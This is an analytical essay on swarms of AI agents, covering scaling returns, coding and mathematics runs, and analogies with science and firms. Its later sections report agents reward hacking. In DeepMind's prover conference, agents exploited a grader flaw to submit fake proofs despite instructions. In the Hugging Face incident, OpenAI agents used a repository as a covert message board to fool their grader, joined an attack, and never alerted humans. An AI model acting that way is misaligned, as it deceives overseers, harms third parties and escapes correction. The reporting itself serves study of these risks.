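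Cursor tried four combinations of models, and the new software did better with all of them. At the four-hour limit, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones. All four new swarms reached 100% when Cursor let them continue. The difference was greatest with Grok 4.5, where the old swarm got so tangled that Cursor paused it before two hours had passed.

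| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts (clashing changes to the same file) | over 70,000 before the pause | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate software packages | 54 | 9 |
| Tests passed after four hours | paused early | 80% |

In the old run, 1,173 different agents edited the most contested file. Planners unaware of each other also built the same component more than once, leaving the project with three separate SQL packages. Counting activity would have been badly misleading, since the swarm that made about 70 times as many changes was the one that failed.

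Cursor's remedies resemble the rules of a well-run engineering team. Planners now make the design decisions themselves, record them in shared documents, and must ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. When two workers' changes clash, a third agent resolves the conflict. Another agent splits up any file that has grown too large. Some reviewers check the work with the worker's full record, and others with only the code.

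The new organisation also produced much smaller programs. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908.

The runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, although the quality was similar. In the most expensive run, GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the workers' tasks, and the workers alone cost $9,373. In the cheapest, Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the rest, and the workers cost $411. Lin concludes that few moments in a large task need a top model. If that holds for research, a useful swarm might need a few expert-level copies and many cheaper ones.

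These runs are good evidence that the return on extra agents depends on how they coordinate, as we would expect from Trammell's argument about a ceiling. They don't show that a swarm beats one agent. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone to see what they would cost, but graded the results only informally. Lin expects that both did well.

Building Anthropic's C compiler was another large software job for a team of agents. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a computer can execute. *Claude Opus 4.6 Unveils ‘Swarm’ Agent Teams* (AI Insight Log) lists a C compiler for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, among the feats of teams of up to 16 agents. This is evidence that such a team can complete a big, intricate job. To find out whether the job needed a team, someone would have to give one agent the same job and the same total budget.

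### A better answer for the same compute

When researchers hold total compute equal, teams often lose their advantage. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study that compared single agents with five kinds of team on two benchmarks for multi-step reasoning. The single agent almost always matched or beat the best team. The Stanford researchers attribute this to agents losing information each time they hand over intermediate results, while a single agent keeps everything in one chain of reasoning. They tested older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

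*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. A team of agents with separate roles did no better than one agent when both made the same number of calls to the model. Even with two to three times as much compute, the team tied the single agent, with both completing 73.9% of the tasks.

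Teams look better on problems where a single agent gets stuck. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents had to write a machine-learning program that labels the points in a network. Single agents averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and had reached only 52.7 after 12. Teams of two scored 57.4 after 6 hours, which is also 12 agent-hours of work.

That gain came mostly from having a second attempt rather than from sharing information. When two agents worked for 6 hours without any contact, the better of their two results averaged 57.6.

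It is less clear whether a large budget should go to many small teams or to many single agents. With 120 agent-hours, the best of ten two-agent teams scored 75.5 and the best of twenty single agents scored 71.4. But there were only ten team runs, and a statistical model fitted to the scores put the single agents slightly ahead, 71.6 to 69.8.

The size of the problem matters too. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) tested agents on planning routes through buildings. In the largest version, each member of the team saw only its own floor, while the single agent saw everything in one prompt. The team met both of the researchers' quality thresholds in 19 of 20 runs, the best of six independent agents in 16, and the single agent in 9. The team's advantage was smaller on smaller maps, where the team met the threshold in 39 of 40 runs and the single agent in 32. Three separate agents working in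 parallel were also faster than the team on the smaller maps, finishing in about four and a half minutes compared with seven.

Some of the measured gains are small. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, 2026) compared teams of agents with self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used. With equal compute, agents that debated each other scored 1.3 percentage points higher than self-consistency, and a method that repeatedly combines several agents' answers scored 2.7 points higher. Self-consistency stopped improving earlier, and the teams' advantage lasted longest on the more complicated tasks.

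Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement between these results. One agent can hold a short puzzle in its working memory, so dividing the puzzle mostly adds handoffs. On a long project, the same agent may fill its memory with details or settle on a poor approach, and then extra agents can help. A million copies would presumably work on long projects, so the results that favour teams are more relevant to them, but those results come from small groups.

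### Answers that one agent doesn't reach

In a paper released on 17 September 2026, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, directly tested whether a team of agents can do more than save time. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher on certain benchmarks even when individual agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. This is the clearest sign so far that a team can do more than save time, but one task is very little to generalise from. A single agent that fails within a generous limit might also succeed with a higher one.

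*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) tested whether teams only pick the best answer that some member already had. Choosing a correct answer whenever any member had found one alone would have scored 59.0% across five benchmarks in mathematics and physics. The teams scored 66.7%, so they must have solved some problems that every member had got wrong alone. The strongest member scored 48.8% alone, and 58.7% when it worked through the same steps as the team with about the same total compute.

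The eight-point lead over that last figure is hard to explain by a difference in compute. It may come partly from the mix of members, since the teams combined agents with different strengths, so identical copies might gain less. The lead was also largest on problems where a member who finds the correct answer can easily show the others that it is correct.

Lin has a different explanation for why swarms can handle larger projects. A single agent has to keep both the overall goal and the details of the current step in its context (the text it can consider at one time), and over a long run it tends to lose track of one of them. A swarm divides planning and coding between planners and workers, so each agent uses its context for one kind of work. Lin suspects this division matters more than working in parallel. If so, the swarm's advantage could shrink as single agents get better at managing long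 contexts.

Adding agents can also fail to get a group past an obstacle. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), groups of agents running a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, played a Minecraft-style game in which players have to obtain better and better materials. In groups of three, five or eight, no agent obtained obsidian, a late-game material, within 30 game days. When a group of three had 60 days, one agent obtained it on day 54. Groups that started with knowledge accumulated in earlier play obtained it within 30 days. More time and inherited knowledge therefore seemed to help in this game, while extra agents didn't, but each run that varied the group size or time limit happened only once, so this is an illustration more than a finding.

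### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The largest swarm that any company has described worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which model how fluids move. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

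OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the run. OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem in which flows stay smooth, and gave other groups the versions in which flows can break down.

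One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a flow that breaks down. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the Millennium problem it had the best chance of solving. Staff moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, and replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available.

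Staff also steered the work by encouraging groups to try different approaches, then using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest can form a vortex that narrows, stretches and speeds up without limit, even though the force on the fluid is smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite.

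The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If 10,000 of them had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of non-stop work for one agent. Each would have written 13 million tokens on average, about 41 per second, and sent around three messages an hour. These averages are rough, because more than one group worked on the problem and many agents joined partway through. OpenAI hasn't given a cost in dollars.

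**Is the proof correct?** After the swarm finished, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. This makes a hidden gap much less likely than in an ordinary manuscript, though mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Soon after the 8 September announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* wrote that the puzzle "now appears solved". OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

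The controversy is over where the method came from. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on the same family of problems and announced a result on the Euler equations the night before OpenAI's announcement. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about their progress and adopting their method for the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way. According to the magazine, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

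OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour influenced the decision to spend so much on these problems, so the run is a poor guide to what a swarm would achieve if nobody had suggested that a solution was within reach.

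OpenAI's Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary. Understanding AI reports his view that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI didn't run that comparison because running thousands of agents is expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

Ord estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for an earlier model's swarms. If that range also applied here, 1,000 agents would have taken three to five times as long as 10,000, or about 12 to 18 days, and a single agent would have taken between one and six years. If 1,000 agents would instead have finished in nearly the same 88 hours that 10,000 took, the other 9,000 added almost no speed.

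The Euler result supports Brown's emphasis on the model. It took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours, which is less than a hundredth of the Navier–Stokes figure. But Brown's 10% is a judgement, and we can't infer from it whether one copy would ever have found either proof.

### Training agents to cooperate

Until recently, most multi-agent systems followed instructions that people wrote by hand. Anthropic's prompts for Claude Research, for example, specified the roles of particular agents and how many to start for a task. In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that companies would replace such rules with training, so that models would learn when to start more agents, how to divide a task and how to avoid interfering with each other's work.

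OpenAI has since started training some of its models in environments with other agents, Brown said in interviews in September 2026. It gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve goals together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. By his account, the problem eased mainly because the models became more general and powerful, but he didn't say what else OpenAI had changed.

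*Avalon-M1* describes this kind of training more openly. It rewarded agents for the result of the whole organisation. As training went on, the lead agents increasingly hired other leaders, which produced a layer of middle management that nobody had prescribed. But the final differences on long tasks were small, so the agents had learned to build an organisation, but not yet one that clearly outperforms a single agent.

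### Will the gains flatten out?

In an October 2026 essay, Ramez Naam uses experiments of this kind to argue against the idea that enough copies of a model will add up to superintelligence. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse on hard problems.

He describes several kinds of diminishing returns, from mildest to most severe. The mildest are power laws. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents (an exponent of 0.5), doubling output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Next are logarithmic returns, where every tenfold increase in agents might add five points on a test. In the most severe case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

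Naam extrapolates from 100 agents to a billion, which is seven tenfold increases, and the result depends heavily on the scaling rule. If each tenfold increase adds five points, a billion agents would score 35 points more than 100 agents. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, a billion agents would produce about 3,000 times as much as 100.

Naam contrasts these experiments with models of AI research that assume much higher returns. In an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam says Chan and colleagues assume even higher returns, with software improving about 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. That would mean a λ of about 1.4, where additional researchers make the existing ones more productive. None of the team experiments described above comes close to supporting such an effect for swarms.

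But there are several reasons to doubt that the curves will stay as flat as Naam expects. One, which he acknowledges, is that there is less experimental data than he would like. Most of the controlled experiments have ten agents or fewer. Anthropic's goes up to 100, but it is one company's test of one model.

The data also come from an early stage, since developers have only recently begun to train models to work together. Cursor's old and new swarms got very different results from the same models, so a curve measured with the old software would have been of little use for predicting the new software's results. Naam agrees that the returns may change, and says this would take breakthroughs in how well agents divide up problems. He adds that the structure of machine-learning problems may itself set a limit.

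Test scores can also make returns look weaker than they are. No score can exceed 100%, so a curve must flatten near the top even if the agents keep getting better. Equal gains in a score can also correspond to equal percentage gains in something else. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, for example, each equal gain in capability score multiplies task length by the same factor. If each tenfold increase in agents added 0.1 to the capability score, capability would grow logarithmically, but task length would grow by about 45% each time, and a million-fold increase in agents would make it nine times as long. This objection doesn't apply if each tenfold increase adds less to the score than the one before, as Naam thinks some experiments already show.

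The extrapolation to a billion agents is the weakest part of Naam's argument. The Anthropic test covers two tenfold steps, from 1 agent to 100, and his chart extends the trend by seven more. Predicting an intelligence explosion by extending a steeper curve just as far has the same problem. The Navier–Stokes run went two of those seven steps beyond the test, but OpenAI has published no runs on that problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, so we can't tell which curve the swarm followed.

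## How far do scientific communities and firms predict what copies would do?

No company has described a swarm of more than about 10,000 agents working on one problem, so people who forecast what a million copies would do often reason from human groups. Several million people work in research worldwide, and a few companies employ more than a million each. These groups achieve things that no member could do alone. Whether copies would do the same depends on what makes the human groups work, and on whether copies have it or can do without it.

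### The collective brain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that humans owe their success far more to accumulated culture than to individual cleverness. Well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local foragers raised families, because the explorers lacked knowledge that nobody could work out alone in a lifetime. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich called a community that builds up such knowledge a "collective brain". They argued that its rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how faithfully they learn from each other and how much they differ.

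Henrich had put part of this idea into a formula in 2004. Suppose that *N* people in each generation try to copy the most skilled person alive. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, and now and then a learner outdoes the teacher. On average, the best skill in the group changes each generation by

β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α.

Large groups gain skill over time, while small ones lose it because no learner happens to match the best teacher. Henrich used this idea to explain why Tasmanians seem to have stopped fishing and making bone tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Archaeologists still dispute his explanation.

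Copying software loses nothing, so for AI copies α is zero and no population is too small to keep what it knows. But exact copying also removes the variation that produced the lucky improvements, so β has to come from somewhere else, such as different tasks, instructions or random choices. In the formula, improvement grows only with the logarithm of population size. With α at zero and the same β, a million copies would improve a skill just 1.9 times as fast as a thousand. Extra researchers probably help more than that, since the model covers a single skill that everyone learns from one expert, while scientists work on many problems at once.

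In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the idea of the collective brain to forecast how AI will develop. They call the idea of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way for minds to work together. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to rebuild it all, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system didn't understand what it did for the economy, and they conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

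Their evidence from AI is an experiment on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' reasoning seems to take the form of an internal debate, with questions, arguments between different perspectives, and reconciliation. Evans and colleagues report that this pattern accounts for the models' better results on hard problems, and that it develops even when training rewards only correct answers. This supports the claim that good reasoning resembles a discussion. It is weaker support for the claim that progress needs a population, because the discussion took place inside one copy, and a second copy adds less if a single model can already criticize its own reasoning.

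The network scientist Petter Holme replied to a related essay by the same group in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He calls the argument from human collective intelligence to AI "hollow", because groups also make each other stupid. He cites, for example, the falling returns to academic science, which he takes to show that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests, without claiming to know, that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out, so that neither people nor agents trained on what people know would get much further. He would rather researchers investigated this than argued from analogies with human society.

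Falling returns in science are poor evidence of stupidity, since returns also fall when ideas get harder to find. Holme's objection to the analogy between human groups and groups of copies is harder to answer. The analogy assumes that groups of copies will be smarter than their members because human groups are, but it doesn't explain why human groups are smarter, and several of the reasons may not apply to software.

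### Dividing the work and sharing the credit

A scientific community does well partly because its members don't all try the same thing. The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who only want to find the truth should all choose the most promising approach, which would leave nobody to try the second best. He argued that ambition helps, because a scientist who wants credit has a reason to leave a crowded field. Michael Strevens developed the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit. Strevens thought this sensible because a second discovery of the same thing is worth almost nothing to society.

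In a made-up example, a hundred scientists can choose between two approaches to a problem. With *n* people, the first approach succeeds with probability 0.6*n*/(*n* + 20), and the second with half that probability. If everyone chooses the first approach, the community has a 50% chance of a solution. But each scientist has only a 0.5% chance of being the one who finds it, and could raise this to about 1.1% by being the only one to switch to the second approach. (This assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently, and that if both succeed, each is equally likely to come first.) Scientists keep switching until 79 are on the first approach and 21 on the second, which raises the community's chance of a solution to 56%. The best possible split, 69 to 31, also gives about 56%.

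Copies don't need ambition to spread across different approaches. Whoever runs them can assign 69 copies to one approach and 31 to the other, and reassign them all as soon as the odds change. OpenAI's staff did something similar in the Navier–Stokes run, when they gave different groups opposite versions of the problem. A human scientist who has spent ten years on a method can't switch as easily and may not want to.

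Central assignment, however, depends on the person or program in charge knowing the odds. A coordinator who wrongly dismisses the second approach will send all hundred copies to the first and bring the chance of success back down to 50%. Human scientists disagree about what is promising, so somebody usually works on an idea that most of the field has rejected. A company could imitate this by letting groups of copies choose for themselves, but only if the copies' judgments differ.

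Scientists also publish to get credit, since they can't claim a discovery they keep secret. Copies that work for one company have no reason to keep results from each other. Companies would still keep secrets from one another, and this could get worse if the most valuable researchers belonged to firms that sell their discoveries.

### Critics, apprentices and funerals

Scientists also check each other's work, and the most determined checkers tend to be those who would gain by finding a mistake, such as rival laboratories. A developer can tell some copies to act as reviewers, as Cursor did with its coding swarms, and those reviewers won't hold back to protect a friendship or a grant. But they could still be weak critics, because they may share the blind spots of the copies they review, and because no member has an interest in overturning a result if the whole group gains from it.

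Much of what scientists know is hard to write down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded using published descriptions alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Such tacit knowledge spreads slowly, through visits and apprenticeships, and some of it is lost when the people who have it die.

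A copy can pass on tacit knowledge by forking. The developer duplicates the running process, including everything it has read and done so far, so both copies have the same experience. A laboratory that could do this with its best technician would never have to train another. Evans and colleagues describe agents that fork for a hard problem, give each new copy a part of it and then recombine the results. Recombining is the difficult step because two forks that have worked apart for a month have learned different things. Unless the developer retrains the model on both forks' experience, each can learn from the other's only by reading about it. Copies that started separately have this problem from the start, even though their weights are identical.

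Turnover also matters. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying what happened after eminent life scientists died prematurely. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field. Outsiders published markedly more, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited.

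A company can replace a generation of copies in seconds by restarting them. The new copies have no reputation to defend and no memory of having argued for the old theory. But this is not quite like students replacing professors, because the new copies have the same weights as the old ones and so keep whatever the model learned in training about which ideas are respectable. Changing those judgments requires a new model, and even a new model learns mostly from the existing literature.

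### Fully automated firms

Dwarkesh Patel thinks most people picture advanced AI as a clever assistant for everyone, and so overlook what copies could do as an organisation. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. He focuses on the advantages they would get from being digital rather than from their individual intelligence. AI workers "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved". (Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller one to imitate it. Merging models means combining what they have learned into one.) He claims that such firms would grow, coordinate and improve at unprecedented speed, and that competition would select among them much faster than it does among human firms.

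The claim about selection is the most original. A company that works well can't copy itself. It can open a second office, but it has to hire new people, who may not pick up the culture. *Philosophy, technology, and the future of work*, a blogger's note on the essay, highlights the possibility of copying whole successful teams as well as talented individuals. If a team of 100 agents had learned to work well together, its owner could save the state of all 100 and start a thousand copies of the team. The owner would then have 100,000 experienced workers without hiring anyone, but would still have to find a thousand different projects worth giving them.

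Patel himself doesn't assume the work would divide neatly. His *Questions about the Future of AI* (2025) asks how large the "parallelization penalty" will be when several workers each see only part of a problem.

Ronald Coase explained in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist. Buying something on the market has costs beyond the price, such as finding a seller, bargaining and checking that the goods are as promised. Doing the work in-house avoids these costs but adds the cost of management. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside. Copies could reduce both costs, so we can't tell from Coase's argument whether they will lead to larger or smaller firms. One reason to expect larger firms is that copies can share everything they learn within a company but have to keep its secrets from copies elsewhere.

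An experiment with AI traders suggests that using a market will still have costs when the traders are software. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* describes a study by Li and colleagues in which 13 models ran competing vending businesses, usually four to a location, through 20 simulated years. The study classified 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained checkable falsehoods, and about a fifth of the flagged emails involved collusion. Across 12 models, average profit fell from $3,076 when a model ran its business alone to $1,447 when it had rivals. Competition for the same customers would explain some of that fall. But a buyer dealing with these agents would have needed to check what they said, and that kind of cost leads firms to do things in-house.

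Anthropic's Frontier Red Team writes that AI agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, giving it a clear request and getting back a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no obvious hierarchy. By this account, today's copies would fit more easily into a company with a plain chain of command than into a scientific community, where nobody is in charge.

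A swarm could replace a department once running the swarm and checking its work cost less than paying the staff. The running cost can already be low, as Cursor's cheapest SQLite run showed, but checking may cost more. Investigators who studied the Hugging Face incident spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts and related data, or around $300 per transcript. At that rate, reading the records of a million agents would cost $300 million. A firm could examine a sample instead, but these investigators missed important parts of what happened until OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. If a swarm replaced the whole firm, somebody with legal standing would still have to own it, because a swarm can't sign a contract or answer for a debt.

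### A conference of a hundred provers

In 2026, Google DeepMind tested something close to a small scientific community. It gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language. Each agent had its own mathematical persona and workspace, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents could post on a public bulletin board and send each other private messages. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to a shared library for all the agents to study.

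The conference also had a priority rule. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture locked that problem permanently, so no other agent could get credit for it.

The agents solved 37 of the problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that made it accept fake proofs. The fakes went into the library like any other accepted work, other agents learned the trick from them, and 27 minutes later the remaining 34 problems had "solutions" too. Every agent had received an instruction not to cheat. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, gives the shares of agents that reacted in each way:

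- Exploiters (9%) ignored the rule and used the flaw.
- Converts (5%) hesitated or refused at first, then joined in.
- Whistleblowers (24%) refused, and warned others or complained.
- Unaware solvers (62%) went on with honest proofs and never noticed.

The agents that switched to cheating had reasons a human researcher would recognise. Some saw fake proofs enter the library without punishment and decided that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. Others repeatedly lost problems to cheats who had done far less work. None of these agents had a career, salary or reputation outside the run, but a scoreboard and a lock were enough to start a race. Copies may not need incentives to work hard, but they respond to incentives, including those a designer creates by accident.

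The most encouraging part is the whistleblowers, whom nobody had assigned to check other agents' work. One audited the library, warned three colleagues privately and refused to prove anything more until the organisers restored order. Another confirmed the flaw with its own test, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Several whistleblowers and some of the cheats proposed technical repairs. So copies of one model, in slightly different roles and circumstances, included both critics and offenders.

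The agents' criticism changed nothing because they had no way to act on it. They couldn't challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read these until the run was over. A journal can retract a fraudulent paper and a university can dismiss its author, and the priority rule is useful only because such penalties exist. Clark reports that the DeepMind researchers want agents to have graduated sanctions and ways to resolve conflicts. They don't think better graders would be enough, since cheats can keep looking for new flaws.

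The researchers also oppose simply cutting the agents off from each other, because the library that spread the cheating also let honest agents discover it. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, but the exact shares come from one model under one set of rules. Without the permanent lock, for instance, honest agents would have had less reason to give up.

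### How the Hugging Face swarm organised itself

The 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that communicated during the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had no organisers. OpenAI had meant each agent to work separately on its own cybersecurity task, but they found a way to use a shared software repository as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened there between 7 and 13 July. Most of the agents were copies of a single internal model. Many had tasks that were impossible by the intended method, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that they thought would grade them.

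Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. The investigators sorted what they could by type:

| Type | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Only about one item in twenty was mainly about coordination. The agents used most of their messages to share information or ask for help, as colleagues in a research field do.

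**Leaders and assignments.** About ten hours after the board opened, an agent joined that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. Even with the same task, neither agent could adopt the other's memory, so the founder sent the newcomer a compressed file of notes and let it take over. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and many of the agents that accepted them delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others.

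The organiser's authority rested on its budget, its information and the willingness of others to go along. It couldn't fire or pay anyone. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Some agents accepted almost certain failure at their own tasks to run an experiment for the group. Agents at DeepMind's conference instead raced for credit, and the rules may explain much of the difference. In DeepMind's run, one agent's success took a problem away from the rest, whereas here a trick that worked for one agent could help them all. The two groups also ran on different companies' models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the rules.

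**Rules and conventions.** The agents developed words for managing shared property, such as "owner", "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". Once, a file that a team depended on disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent proposed a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, which was too short for anyone to answer. A third agent found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

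Two agents independently thought of personal mailboxes, about five hours apart, and others copied the second version. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name. The group responded by using digital signatures, a way to prove who wrote a message. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board had 429 signed messages, though one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

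The agents adopted vetoes, mailboxes and signatures far faster than human societies developed them, but they already knew about all three from their training. The episode therefore shows how fast copies can adopt human institutions, and is much weaker evidence about whether they could invent new ones. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone, but they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

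The agents argued about methods and sometimes acted on objections. MINT Research mentions one that proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as manipulation. But few agents questioned the project itself. Of 533 agents on the board when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% joined the attack and one declined outright. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

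Nobody corrected the group's central belief either, which was that the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks within hours by submitting answers they had already worked out. An agent shut down once it submitted, so it couldn't tell the others its score. Human research fields have outsiders who benefit from showing that such a belief is wrong, whereas these agents all had the same goal and had read the same description of the test.

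Far more of DeepMind's agents objected. One possible reason is that they had an explicit rule against cheating and an address for complaints, even if nobody was reading what they sent. One of OpenAI's agents wondered whether it could notify someone and concluded that there was "no user".

Most of the board's members disappeared at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and by early that morning all eleven main coordinators of the attack were gone. A company that lost its whole management overnight would be in serious trouble, and activity on the board did fall sharply. But the messages remained on the board, and a later set of agents found it after 13 July and took up digital signatures from the earlier agents who had used them.

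## Do copies of one model make the same mistakes?

The agents in the Hugging Face swarm were wrong about how the test would grade them, and none of the 1,200 corrected the mistake. A group can be more accurate than its members, but only if they make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so we should expect them to make the same mistakes more often than unrelated people would.

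### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how a jury's reliability depends on its size. Suppose *M* voters choose between two answers, and each has a probability *p* of choosing the right one. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

(*M* choose *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*M* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *M*/2, where *k* is the number of voters who are right. If *p* is above one half, this sum approaches 1 as *M* grows. A single voter with *p* = 0.6 is right 60% of the time, while a majority of 101 such voters is right 98% of the time. With a million voters, even *p* = 0.51 makes a wrong majority practically impossible. If *p* is below one half, a large majority is almost certain to be wrong.

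The theorem assumes that the voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. To see what happens without this assumption, suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Each estimate's error has variance σ² (a measure of its typical size), and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

- The sum of the errors has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². The second term comes from the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs.
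- The average of the errors therefore has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.
- The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*.

The two averages are equally precise when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

so *m* is the effective number of independent opinions. Survey statisticians use this formula because people from the same household tend to give similar answers. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

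| Correlation ρ | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With ρ = 0.1, a million copies are worth 10 independent opinions, and the first hundred copies already provide most of that.

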